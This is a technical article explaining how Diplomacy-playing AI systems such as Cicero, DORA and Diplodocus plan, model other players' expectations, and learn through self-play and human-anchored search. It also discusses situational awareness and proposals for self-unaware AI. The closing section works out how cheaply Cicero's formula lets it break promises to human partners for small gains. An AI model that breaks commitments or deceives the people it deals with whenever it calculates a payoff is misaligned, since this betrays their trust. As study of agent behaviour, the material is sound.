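# Diplomacy-playing AI and domains where other agents react to the solver

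## The game of Diplomacy and the question it raises about self-knowledge

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each command one of the Great Powers of Europe in the years before the First World War. Allan Calhamer finished designing it in 1954, and it went on sale in 1959. The game uses no dice. Players get their countries at random, and after that everything depends on the orders they write and what they persuade each other to do.

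AI researchers have worked on Diplomacy for decades, largely because its players negotiate with one another. In 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues presented Cicero in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. Cicero, a system from Meta, combines a language model (a program trained to produce text) with a planning program. It was the first AI system to reach human level at the full game, and it finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game in an anonymous online league.

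A chess program can find a good move without a model of itself. In Diplomacy, the other six players form expectations about the program, including whether it will keep its word, and act on them. This raises the question of whether a system must represent those expectations to play well. The answer matters beyond the game because some proposals for safe AI depend on building capable systems that lack self-knowledge.

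### The rules

The board divides Europe into 75 provinces, and 34 of them contain a supply centre. Each centre a player controls supports one unit, an army or a fleet. Six of the powers begin with three centres and Russia begins with four, which leaves twelve unowned centres to capture in the opening turns. After that, players can gain centres only by taking them from each other. Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), a player who controls 18 centres, one more than half, wins outright, and the survivors may also agree to stop earlier and share a draw. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), games end far more often by agreement than in an outright win, or, in tournaments, at a fixed date, when a scoring formula divides the points.

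Players begin each turn by talking, usually in pairs and often in private. They then secretly write an order for each of their units, and everyone reveals their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit. A fleet at sea can also carry an army across the water.

All units have equal strength, and a province has room for only one. If a lone army attacks another lone army, both stay where they are. To win, the attacker needs support from a second unit, which gives up its own move to add its strength to the attack. An attack succeeds only if it is stronger than the force opposing it, so two units beat one and three beat two. The supporting unit may belong to a different player. Its order has to match the move it supports, so an order to support "Munich to Silesia" has no effect if the army in Munich goes to Tyrolia instead.

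Each power starts with three or four units and has between two and five neighbours, so it makes little progress alone. Players bargain for support, but as Calhamer (1975) wrote in *Introduction to Diplomacy*, "nothing said is binding". Even the rulebook's example of a traffic jam involves a lie. Russia has told Germany that its army will leave Prussia. Germany orders an army from Berlin into Prussia and a fleet from Kiel into Berlin, but the Russian army stays, so neither German unit can move.

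Players call this version, with free private negotiation, full-press Diplomacy. In no-press Diplomacy they may not communicate at all and can only submit orders.

### A promise of support, worked through

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate Cicero's planning with a small deal between Austria and Italy. Austria will move its army from Vienna to Bohemia, and Italy's army in Tyrolia will support the move. Suppose also that an unsupported German army is holding Bohemia, and that Italy has a second army in Venice, next to an Austrian fleet in Trieste.

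Austria now has two sensible uses for the army in Vienna. It can march on Bohemia as agreed, or stay in Vienna and support the fleet in Trieste. Italy can use its army in Tyrolia to support Austria's march, or to support its own attack from Venice on Trieste. The table shows the four outcomes, with invented values listed first for Austria and then for Italy.

| | Italy keeps its promise | Italy attacks Trieste |
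|---|---|---|
| Austria marches | Austria takes Bohemia (+1, +1) | The march fails and Trieste falls (−2, +2) |
| Austria guards Trieste | Nothing moves (0, 0) | Nothing moves, and Italy has made an enemy (0, −1) |

The Austrian army in Vienna can take Bohemia only with Italian support, which gives it a strength of two against one. If Italy attacks instead, the army fails to enter Bohemia and two Italian armies push the Austrian fleet out of Trieste, a supply centre. If Austria stays at home, an honest Italy wastes its order supporting a move that Austria didn't make, and a dishonest Italy's attack fails because the defence is equally strong.

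Let *q* be Austria's estimate of the probability that Italy keeps its promise. For Austria, marching is worth *q* − 2(1 − *q*), or 3*q* − 2, and guarding is worth 0, so Austria should march only if *q* is above two thirds. Let *p* be Italy's estimate of the probability that Austria marches. For Italy, keeping the promise is worth *p* and breaking it is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, so breaking it is worth more whenever *p* is above one half.

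So Italy gains from betrayal only if the other player trusts it. Before writing its orders, Italy has to judge how far Austria believes it, and Austria has to judge whether Italy feels believed, because showing too much confidence invites an attack. The values are made up, but the situation is common. Calhamer describes an opening in which Austria withdraws from Trieste and Italy from Venice on the first move, which frees a unit for each to use elsewhere. If one withdraws and the other attacks, the victim loses a centre and probably the game. The two can disengage safely, but this is complicated and takes a couple of moves, and some pairs of players simply trust each other.

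### Why a chess position is different

In game theory, a policy is a probability distribution over the actions a player may take in a situation, such as Austria marching half the time and guarding half the time. A best response is the action with the highest expected value given the other players' policies. If Italy keeps its word with probability 0.8, Austria's best response is to march. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. No single box of the table is an equilibrium, because in each one a player would do better by switching. In the only equilibrium, Austria marches half the time and Italy keeps its promise two-thirds of the time.

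In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, Go or two-person poker, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. If the game is balanced, a player that follows an equilibrium policy does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, and so can ignore what the opponent thinks of it.

Diplomacy contains small situations of this kind. Calhamer describes a "guessing game" in which Italy owns Tunis and Naples and has one fleet near both, while a Turkish fleet threatens both. If the two fleets head for the same port, they block each other. Otherwise, Turkey takes a supply centre. If the ports are equally valuable, Italy can choose between them by tossing a coin, and Turkey then succeeds half the time, however closely it has studied the Italian player's habits.

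Chess players do not even need the coin. Both see the whole board and move in turn, so the rules and the position determine the best moves, whoever is playing. Strong players sometimes steer towards positions that a particular opponent dislikes, but a perfect player would not need to. A formal proof has no opponent at all, and whether each step follows from earlier ones does not depend on who wrote it.

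The deal over Bohemia lacks this protection because it is not zero-sum. Both players gain if Austria marches and Italy helps. Italy earns an average of 0.5 with its equilibrium policy if Austria plays its part of the equilibrium. Against an overcautious Austria that always guards Trieste, Italy loses a third of a point per turn with the same policy, but would lose nothing by being honest. To do well, Italy has to find out which policy Austria is following.

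The same boundary limits self-play, a popular training method in which a game program improves by playing against copies of itself. In finite two-player zero-sum games, certain self-play methods will find a policy that no opponent can beat on average, given enough computation. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that almost all the earlier breakthroughs in game-playing AI came in such games. Self-play has no such guarantee in Diplomacy, and in their experience an agent trained purely by self-play did poorly among several human players.

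### Four things that "a model of oneself" can mean

Italy must know something about itself to make its decision. But "a model of oneself" can mean several kinds of knowledge, and a system can have one without the others.

The most modest form of self-knowledge is knowing which power one plays. A program that writes Italy's orders has to tell Italy's units from Austria's, just as a chess program has to track which side it is playing. Some definitions of self-awareness already count this. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a 2019 proposal for an AI whose model of the world contains no concept of "me", classes an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent (a program that learns by trial and reward) as self-aware because it has a special category for its own actions. That standard makes every game-playing program of this type self-aware, so it doesn't capture the interesting differences between them.

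A player may also estimate what others believe about that power or expect it to do. This is the self as seen by others. Estimating it requires a second-order model, which is a model of another agent that includes that agent's model of oneself. Calhamer recommended that beginners imagine playing the other person's country and ask which offers they would welcome from the country they are actually playing. He also warned that a player who makes no alliances may arouse suspicion and provoke a pre-emptive attack. The attack may come even if the suspicion is wrong about that player's plans.

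Reputation takes longer to build. An Italy that broke its word in 1902 will get different offers in 1905, so players have to remember how their own conduct looked to the others over many turns. Calhamer distinguished "alliance" players, who in the extreme case never break a pact, from "balance-of-power" players, who will break one to stop somebody from growing too strong. Someone who can rely on an alliance player may leave their common border empty and send everything to the front. In his account, people often misjudge which type their partner is because they expect others to play as they do. Alliance players therefore keep no reserve against a partner who might attack, and balance-of-power players hold back units to guard against partners who never would.

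Last, a player may have machine self-knowledge, meaning it knows that it is an AI program, how it works or where it runs. Much writing on AI safety discusses this as situational awareness, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines as a system's ability to understand what it is, recognise its circumstances and adapt its behaviour to them. In one test it describes, a language model is told to answer in German if it is an AI and in English if it is not. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides situational awareness into five levels, from recognising that one is an AI to predicting one's own behaviour.

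None of this affects the calculation about Trieste, which would be the same for a human and a program. Machine self-knowledge can still matter because of how the other players react to a machine. After earlier experiments with no-press Diplomacy, some human participants said they had tried to identify the AI agent so they could attack it. The researchers cited the risk of such bias when they decided not to tell Cicero's opponents which games included a program. If players suspect that one of them is a machine, an accurate estimate of what they believe about Italy would include that suspicion.

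Published classifications tend to use different categories. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) sorts awareness by its object: one's own thinking (metacognition), one's identity and limits (self-awareness), other agents and social norms (social awareness), and the surrounding context (situational awareness). Italy's estimate of Austria's opinion of Italy belongs to two of these categories, since it concerns both another mind and oneself. A system could in principle describe itself accurately and read other people well, but still fail to combine the two abilities.

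### The claim to be tested

The solver is the system trying to find a good move, answer or plan. A reactive domain is one that contains agents whose behaviour depends on what they expect of the solver or believe about it. The claim is that competent play in a reactive domain requires the solver to have some representation of itself as others see it. The claim does not extend to requiring a running record of its reputation or any knowledge of being a machine.

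If the claim is true, keeping an AI ignorant of itself has a drawback. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* argues that a system that doesn't know it exists would have no motive to manipulate people or preserve itself. The proposal is for a system that answers questions, and the paper concedes in a footnote that a self-unaware *agent* would immediately start modelling itself and adjusting to that model. A commenter objected that even a predictor often does better if it knows that it affects the world.

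The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reported in its *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019) that Kumar and Garrabrant, two researchers associated with it, wanted the field to prioritise approaches that "work well in the absence of human models". A solver with no model of people cannot estimate what they expect of it. If that claim holds, the solver will negotiate poorly, and its designers would have to confine it to problems where no other agents react to it.

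There are decent reasons for doubt, some of them from the deal over Bohemia. Italy needs only *p*, the chance that Austria marches, to choose its order. Trust partly determines *p*, but Italy could estimate *p* from how often Austrian players marched after similar conversations in a large record of past games, without considering what Austria believes. Italy could also skip the estimate and roll a die, keeping its promise two times in three, if it can accept the losses against cautious opponents. And a system trained to imitate human players might learn their habits of promising and suspecting without any component that represents how other players see it.

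The claim's meaning therefore depends heavily on what counts as "some representation". If every learned habit that happens to suit a suspicious opponent counts, the claim is true by definition and useless to a designer. A usable test would require the system to contain a quantity that represents what other players expect of it and changes when their information changes. Removing that quantity should also make the system play worse.

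## Why learning by self-play is not enough among human allies

In Diplomacy, self-play lacks the guarantee it has in two-player zero-sum games. Researchers who built a series of programs for no-press Diplomacy between 2019 and 2022 found that a program trained only with copies of itself plays poorly with other players.

### What an equilibrium guarantees against one opponent

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of a two-player zero-sum game. Each player secretly picks one of two actions. The numbers are Row's winnings, which Column pays.

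| | Column plays b1 | Column plays b2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays a1 | −1 | +2 |
| Row plays a2 | +1 | −3 |

If Row always plays the same action, Column will notice and win every time. Suppose instead that Row plays a1 with probability 4/7 and a2 with probability 3/7. Against b1, Row's average result is −4/7 + 3/7, or −1/7. Against b2, it is 8/7 − 9/7, also −1/7. Row's average is therefore the same whether Column knows Row's policy exactly or is completely wrong about it.

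The game slightly favours Column, who can secure that seventh of a point by playing b1 with probability 5/7. If the players toss a coin for seats, the game becomes balanced, and anyone who plays the equilibrium policy for their seat will at least break even on average.

The same reasoning applies to every game of this type and explains why an equilibrium player can ignore what its opponent thinks. In equilibrium, Column can't do better against Row's policy by switching to another choice, and anything it loses by switching goes to Row.

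### Why the guarantee fails with allies

No-press Diplomacy is also zero-sum, because the seven players' scores always add up to one. In a draw, most of the studies below calculate each player's score by squaring their number of supply centres and dividing by the sum of everyone's squares. An even share is one seventh, or 14.3%. But when one player makes a mistake, any of the other six can benefit, and the mistake may also hurt an uninvolved player.

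An invented three-player game shows the problem. Austria, Italy and Russia each name one of the other two. If two name each other, they split one point and the third gets nothing. If no two name each other, each player gets a third of a point.

Suppose Austria and Italy name each other and Russia names Austria. No player can gain by changing only its own choice, so this is an equilibrium. Russia gets nothing even though it plays its part of the equilibrium. There are similar equilibria in which Russia pairs up with Austria or with Italy.

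Suppose Austria learned the game by playing copies of itself, and Austria and Italy always paired up in those games. It then meets an Italy that names Russia and a Russia that names Austria. If Austria names Italy out of habit, no two players match and it gets a third of a point. If it names Russia instead, they match and it gets half a point. To do better, Austria has to predict Russia's choice. It could learn to do this from experience, without working out what Russia expects of Austria.

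Diplomacy has many conventions that allies must share. For example, two allies attacking a third player must agree on which unit attacks and which supports, and either arrangement may be stable among players who are used to it. In self-play, copies of one program have the same habits and always match, so the program learns nothing about partners with different habits.

Having more than two players does not always defeat self-play. It also worked in six-player poker, which offers much less scope for cooperation.

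### From imitating people to planning among them

Even without messages, Diplomacy players communicate through their orders. They offer an alliance by supporting someone's unit, or propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit may enter. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) trained a neural network called DipNet to imitate this behaviour, using 156,468 human games, 33,279 of them played without messages. Earlier programs had relied mostly on hand-written rules.

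DipNet receives the current board and the orders from the previous movement phase. For each support order, the input records who gave the support, who received it and against whom, which helps the network infer alliances. Given the correct orders for a player's preceding units, DipNet predicted the next unit's order correctly 61.3% of the time. It predicted a player's complete set of orders correctly 23.5% of the time. Removing the previous phase's orders from the input made little difference overall, but for the sixteenth unit in a sequence, the share of support orders predicted correctly fell from 32.2% to 25.9%.

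Those previous orders include the player's own. DipNet's prediction for Russia can therefore change after Austria helps or attacks Russia, even though the network has no separate component for Russia's opinion of Austria. Learned habits like this make it hard to decide whether a system represents itself as others see it.

Paquette and colleagues then trained a copy of DipNet further through about 20,000 updates of self-play. Later evidence on this version is mixed. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) says the extra training led to a breakdown in cooperation. But in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), the self-play version scored 18.9% against six copies of the original DipNet, better than an even one-seventh share. Against six copies of that paper's own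 imitation network, it scored 10.5%, about the same as the original DipNet's 11.6%.

Gray and colleagues instead built SearchBot, which plans before each move. An imitation network first proposes the most likely sets of orders for each power, usually five times as many sets as the power has units. SearchBot then looks for an equilibrium among these proposals using regret matching, in which simulated players choose orders repeatedly and each shifts towards the orders that would have done better against the others' choices. To evaluate an outcome, SearchBot simulates another two or three movement phases with everyone following the imitation network, then estimates the value of the resulting position using a function also learned from human games.

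SearchBot played 116 anonymous games against people on the popular website webDiplomacy, where it averaged 26.6% under each game's own scoring rules and ranked 17th of 901 players. The top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention tried to find its weaknesses in 35 games, each with one human against six copies of the program. They averaged 5.7%, compared with 39.1% against DipNet.

Regret matching is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium in a game like Diplomacy, let alone one that suits human partners. SearchBot drew both its candidate orders and its assumptions about future play from human games, so its success did not show whether a program could play well without human data.

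### DORA, superhuman against one opponent

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues tested this with DORA, which started from random play and trained without any human games. On each turn of self-play, one network proposes orders and regret matching finds an approximate equilibrium among them. The first network then learns to propose the equilibrium orders, and a second learns to estimate their value. Since a player can have more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders, DORA also makes small changes to promising sets and keeps any that do better.

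DORA was first trained on a two-player variant of Diplomacy in which France fights Austria. Five leading players of the variant, ranked between 1st and 29th on webDiplomacy, played 26 games against it. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, the harder side. Its overall average was 78% after a correction for luck.

Even this agent only approximated an equilibrium. A program trained specifically to beat it won 90.5% of their games, so a superhuman player can still have weaknesses that the theoretical guarantee would rule out.

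For the full game, Bakhtin and colleagues trained a separate DORA with smaller networks. They also trained a version that started from human games and kept using a human-trained network to propose orders during self-play. The table gives the average score of one agent playing against six copies of another. An even share is 14.3%.

| One player | Six opponents | Score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
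| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Human-started version | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started version | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored below an even share when it played among six SearchBots. Weakness alone doesn't explain this, because SearchBot won almost nothing among six DORAs. Two versions of DORA that differed only in their random training seeds also did badly in games with each other. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that self-play had probably reached different equilibria in different runs, and that an outsider to any of them would struggle.

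More self-play made the human-started version worse at playing with human-like partners. It scored 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, but only 28.4% after 300,000.

A year later, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported how a retrained version of DORA performed in a tournament against several humans at once. It played 50 games, each against six people, and its average score was 13%, with a standard error of 3 points. That is close to an even share among seven players, but it ranked only 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. An agent trained by the same method had beaten some of the best players in the world in games with a single opponent.

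Three Diplomacy experts reviewed some of DORA's games without knowing which agent they were watching. One said DORA misjudged what humans were likely to do and didn't account for vindictiveness. As Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack. Another complained that it attacked too many players at once, "not considering that attacking those people will turn them against it".

This fits the claim that competent play requires some idea of how one's conduct looks to others. It is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because bad tactics probably explain some of DORA's poor result. The experts also criticised its openings, its defence and its blunders when it was working alone.

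### Planning with an anchor in human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues found that DORA predicted only 29.1% of the orders in a set of human games. Imitation networks predicted human orders much better but played badly. Their algorithm, piKL, combines imitation with planning. It looks for policies with a high expected value, minus a penalty for departing from an anchor policy, a prediction of human play learned from past games.

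For player *i*, the objective is

Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λᵢ · KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here πᵢ is the player's policy, π₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's policies, and uᵢ is the player's expected value given all of them. The anchor policy is τᵢ. The anchor strength λᵢ is zero or more and sets the size of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

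KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ) = Σₐ πᵢ(a) · ln[πᵢ(a) / τᵢ(a)]

The sum runs over all the player's actions *a*, each a complete set of orders for one turn. The divergence is zero if the policy equals the anchor. It grows quickly if the policy gives high probability to actions that people rarely choose.

The algorithm works in rounds. In each round, every simulated player updates its policy and draws an action from it. In the notation of Bakhtin and colleagues, the update is

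πᵢᵗ(a) ∝ exp{ [Qᵗ⁻¹(a) + λ · ln τᵢ(a)] / (κₜ₋₁ + λ) }

The letter *t* is the round number. Qᵗ⁻¹(a) is the average value that action *a* would have earned against the other players' choices in the rounds so far. The temperature κₜ₋₁ keeps the policy from changing too sharply in early rounds and shrinks as the rounds continue. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the program divides the results by their total to get probabilities that add to one.

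Suppose a player has two actions, one that people choose 80% of the time and one that they choose 20% of the time. The usual action has a value of 0.14, which is about an even share, and the rarer one has a value of 0.20. If the other players' policies stay fixed and κ is zero, as if the calculation had run for a very long time, the update reduces to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

With λ = 0.1, the usual action has a weight of 0.8 × e¹·⁴, or about 3.24, and the better action has a weight of 0.2 × e², or about 1.48. The probability of the better action is therefore 1.48 divided by 4.72, or about 31%. This is up from 20%, but the planner still mostly does what people do.

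With λ = 0.01, the same difference in value counts ten times as much, so the better action has about 100 times the weight of the usual one and its probability rises to about 99%.

When λ is 0.1, choosing the better action 31% of the time maximizes the objective. Copying the anchor exactly has an expected value of 0.152 and no penalty. Always choosing the better action has an expected value of 0.20, but the penalty of 0.161 leaves only 0.039. The 31% mixture has an expected value of about 0.159 and a penalty of less than 0.004, which leaves about 0.155.

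In a real game, the other policies change too. Simulated Russia and simulated Austria each adjust to the other's choices. The anchor keeps all the policies near conventions that human players would recognise, so the search is less likely to end in an equilibrium that only programs play.

Jacob and colleagues compared several anchor strengths on no-press Diplomacy. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more and predicted human orders better than a search without an anchor. The gain in playing strength was small when they mixed eight different agents. piKL averaged 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for an otherwise similar search without an anchor, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. Both searches took their candidate orders from an imitation network, so the version without an anchor was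 already fairly close to human play.

### Opponents who do not know the player's type

With a single λ, every simulated player keeps equally close to human habits. To allow for differences between players, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues developed a variant, DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL), that replaces the fixed λ with a probability distribution. In each round, the algorithm draws a new λ for each simulated player and uses it to update that player's policy.

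Each possible λ can be read as a type of player. The lower a player's λ, the more readily it departs from custom to take a more valuable action. All the simulated players know how common each type is, but not which type any particular rival is. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) uses the same approach to model people with different levels of skill in the cooperative card game Hanabi.

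Diplodocus, the agent built on DiL-piKL, gives the types 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 equal chances after the first turn, but it always plays as the lowest type itself. In the example with two actions, the first three types would almost always choose the better action, and the last would choose it 31% of the time. Rivals who know only the mixture should therefore expect the better action about 83% of the time, while Diplodocus would take it practically every time.

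The planner thus separates what others expect it to do from what it will do. Bakhtin and colleagues describe this as modelling the fact that the other players don't know the agent's true type. This comes close to modelling how others see the agent, but it relies on an assumption about a typical player rather than an estimate of what a particular rival thinks. The mixture of types also stays the same even if Diplodocus attacks its allies for five turns. Its past conduct can still affect its predictions through the board and the recent orders, but it keeps no record of its reputation.

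Diplodocus learned through self-play much as DORA did, but it used DiL-piKL instead of regret matching and added a fixed anchor from human games. Two versions played in the 2022 tournament. Diplodocus-Low had trained with the types 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. Sixty-two people played 200 games, each with six humans and one anonymous program. The organisers paid the players by the hour to discourage collusion.

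| Agent | Average score | Rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The ranks come from a rating that also accounts for the opponents and the power each player was assigned, and the ± values are one standard error. The errors are too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans or BRBot, but it is much clearer that DORA did worse.

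BRBot's sixth place is some evidence against the view that good play requires a model of other players' expectations. BRBot learned an approximate best response to a network that imitated humans. Its simulated opponents in training therefore did not predict what it was likely to do, and reacted to its moves only as people in the recorded games had reacted to similar ones.

Diplodocus-Low clearly beat BRBot in tests among programs, scoring 29% to BRBot's 18%. But five of the eight opponents also used DiL-piKL, which may have favoured Diplodocus. Even without that possible advantage, the result would not show how much modelling expectations helped, because the two agents also learned from different opponents.

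The experts who criticised DORA all named a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to work with, though not always the same one. One expert found Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another found it very weak. Diplodocus-High tended to keep proposing an alliance after the other player had declined it. Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, which sometimes undid its efforts to win a partner over.

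The experts also found some of the play too risky. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Diplodocus commits to strategies that depend on how other players act, and attributes this to its training. Reinforcement learning favours a high average reward, while people often give more weight to the worst case and leave a margin of safety.

Cicero uses a version of piKL whose predictions also depend on the players' messages to each other. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) later adapted a large language model to the game without messages. The model reads a written description of the board and chooses an order for one unit at a time, taking into account the orders it has already chosen, so it doesn't have to compare huge numbers of complete sets of orders.

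DipLLM's training still relies on the earlier systems. Xu and colleagues collected games played by DipNet, used piKL with DipNet as the anchor to estimate the value of different orders, and trained the language model to approximate the policy given by piKL's formula. They report that DipLLM outperformed Cicero at no-press Diplomacy with 1.5% of the training data, though they had to estimate how much data Cicero used from its use of computer chips. The opponents they describe were other programs, so the result doesn't show how well DipLLM would cooperate with people.

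## How Cicero predicts what each player expects it to do

Diplodocus plans as if all its rivals have the same information about it. This is reasonable in no-press Diplomacy, where everyone sees the same board and past orders. In the full game, Italy may have made Austria a promise that France doesn't know about. Cicero therefore makes a separate prediction for each of the other six players, and each one includes a prediction of Cicero's own orders.

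Cicero plans again whenever it sends or receives a message. When the turn ends, it plays the orders it chose most recently.

### From the conversation to a first prediction

Cicero starts each round of planning with the anchor policy, the prediction of human play that piKL stays close to. To produce this prediction, Bakhtin and colleagues further trained a language model, already trained on Diplomacy messages, to predict players' orders in human games. The model reads the conversation, the board, the recent orders, the player's rating and some details about the game.

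The model predicts everyone's orders from one player's point of view. If that player is England, the model reads only England's conversations, because a person playing England could not see what Austria wrote to Italy.

A player that simply followed this model would be easy to fool. The *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* describe a position in which the model gives a 94% chance that England will convoy an army to Norway. Russia would much rather see that army in Belgium, so it thanks England for agreeing to send it there, although England never agreed. The model then gives an 85% chance that the army will go to Belgium. The *Supplementary Materials* suggest that people in the recorded games rarely sent such thanks without a real agreement, so the model learned to treat the message as evidence of one. Meta's *CICERO* (2022) gives a similar example in which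 a false claim about an agreement could lead a program that imitates human players to abandon Paris.

To correct such mistakes, Cicero also considers how much each action is worth. It can't evaluate every possible set of orders, so it first makes a shortlist for each player:

1. It samples 30 sets of orders from the anchor policy.
2. It samples up to 1,024 more from a faster network that doesn't read messages, and keeps the 30 that this network considers most likely.
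3. It uses the anchor model to calculate how likely each of these 60 sets is after the conversation, and keeps the top 35.

The faster network learned through self-play, so it can suggest good orders that people seldom think of. But an action that looks very unlikely given the conversation may not reach the final 35, however valuable it is.

### Planning with one player at a time

If Cicero ran piKL for all seven players together, as Diplodocus does, every simulated player would react to every conversation. For example, if Cicero were playing Italy and discussed a move to Venice with Austria, the simulated France would adjust to a plan that the real France had never heard of.

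Cicero instead runs six separate calculations, one with each other player. For England, it computes an anchor policy for itself and another for England, both based on the messages between the two of them, the board and the recent orders. It then runs 256 iterations of DiL-piKL, the version of piKL in which players have randomly drawn anchor strengths. Each iteration has five steps:

1. Cicero draws one λ for its simulated self and another for the simulated England.
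2. It draws a set of orders for each from the policy that goes with that λ.
3. The faster network chooses orders for the remaining five players, given those two sets.
4. Cicero works out the resulting position and uses a value function, also trained through self-play, to estimate both players' final scores.
5. It uses these estimates to update the two policies for the next iteration.

λ has six possible, equally likely values from 0.001 to 0.3, each about three times the one before. The wide range is meant to make Cicero's plans work with many kinds of opponent, including those who act on what they have said and those who don't.

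Cicero adjusts these values to the position. It raises λ when the players' prospects are unusually uncertain, because its developers had noticed that people seemed less sensitive to small differences in value in such positions. It also multiplies λ by ten on the first turn, when people play a wide variety of openings.

After 256 iterations, Cicero has a predicted policy for England. It repeats the process for the other five players. In the league games, Cicero used a separate computer for each conversation and another to update its orders, so that it could reply quickly enough in five-minute turns.

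### Merging the predictions and choosing the orders

The six predictions treat the other players as independent, but those players also talk to one another. Germany may have promised to support France into either the Ruhr or Munich. Cicero cannot determine which, but it should still predict that Germany's support will match France's move.

Cicero deals with this by drawing 1,000 combinations of orders from its six predictions and giving each combination a weight:

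w(a) = π(a₁, …, a₆) / [π(a₁) × … × π(a₆)]

Here π is the policy of the faster network, which learned from human games how players' orders tend to go together. The numerator is the probability of the whole combination, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the six players chose independently.

Suppose France is equally likely to attack the Ruhr or Munich, and Germany is equally likely to support either attack. If they act independently, their orders match only half the time. If the network estimates a 95% chance that their orders match, each matching pair has a weight of 0.475/0.25, or 1.9, and each mismatched pair has a weight of 0.025/0.25, or 0.1. After weighting, Cicero expects the orders to match 95% of the time. It can then predict that Germany and France will probably cooperate, but not which of the two places they will attack.

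Cicero then chooses its own orders from its shortlist. It picks the action *a* with the highest value of

u(a, π₋ᵢ) + λ · ln τ(a)

The first term is Cicero's expected score if the others follow the merged prediction. In the second, τ(a) is the anchor policy's probability for action a, and λ is fixed at 0.003. Cicero chooses a single set of orders at this point instead of randomising between several plans, because its messages have to be consistent with what it intends to do.

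### Two versions of Cicero

Each round of planning therefore involves both a simulated Cicero, which appears in each calculation with another player, and the actual program, which chooses the orders.

The simulated version is Cicero as its partner might see it. It starts from an anchor policy based only on messages that the partner has read. Cicero draws this version's λ at random because, according to the paper, the other players don't know which type Cicero is. Meta describes this step as predicting "what other players think the agent's policy will be".

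Suppose Cicero plays Italy in the deal over Bohemia. Friendly messages with Austria make the simulated Italy more likely to keep its promise. Marching then becomes more valuable for the simulated Austria, so Cicero raises its estimate of the chance that Austria will march. If Cicero has secretly arranged with Germany to attack Austria, it leaves its messages with Germany out of this calculation, so the attack can surprise the simulated Austria as it can the real one.

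These simulated versions of Cicero may differ, for example if one partner has read a promise of peace and another a proposal for war. Cicero doesn't need to reconcile them, because it keeps only the predictions of the other players when it makes its final choice of orders. A partner's expectations of Cicero can therefore influence those orders by changing what Cicero predicts the partner will do.

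Diplodocus chooses its own orders in the same seven-player calculation that predicts its rivals' orders, whereas Cicero chooses its orders in a separate final step. Bakhtin and colleagues used a smaller λ in that step than in most of the simulations so that the conversation would strongly influence Cicero's predictions of other players, but Cicero could still reject the most human-like action if it was poor.

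### The price of breaking a promise

The final formula makes it possible to calculate how strongly a promise binds Cicero. Suppose the anchor policy gives a probability of 0.9 to an action that keeps a promise and 0.1 to one that breaks it. The pull towards keeping the promise is

0.003 × (ln 0.9 − ln 0.1) = 0.003 × ln 9 ≈ 0.0066

This is 0.0066 of a game's total score, compared with an average score of 0.143. Cicero will break the promise if it expects to gain more than about a twentieth of an average score.

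Capturing one supply centre can be worth much more than that. If a game ends with six players on five centres and one on four, each of the six scores about 0.151. If one of the six had taken a centre from another, its score would have been about 0.214. The difference is nearly ten times the score lost to the promise.

The penalty for breaking the promise grows slowly as the anchor policy assigns more probability to keeping it. With probabilities of 0.999 for keeping it and 0.001 for breaking it, the penalty is still only about 0.021. For the penalty to equal an average score, the anchor policy would have to make keeping the promise more than 10²⁰ times as likely as breaking it. In practice, an action that unlikely would probably not be on the shortlist.

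This calculation comes from the published formula and compares only two actions. In a real position, many different sets of orders may keep the same promise. If nine of them and a single betrayal each have a probability of 0.1, the formula favors none of the honest options over the betrayal.

Under the same assumptions, the table shows how far the simulated Cicero can differ from the one that plays. It uses the six unadjusted values of λ and invented gains, and it holds the partner's policy fixed.

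| Gain from breaking the promise | Chance that the simulated Cicero keeps it | What Cicero plays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | Keeps it |
| 0.005 | 70% | Keeps it |
| 0.02 | 53% | Breaks it |
| 0.05 | 40% | Breaks it |

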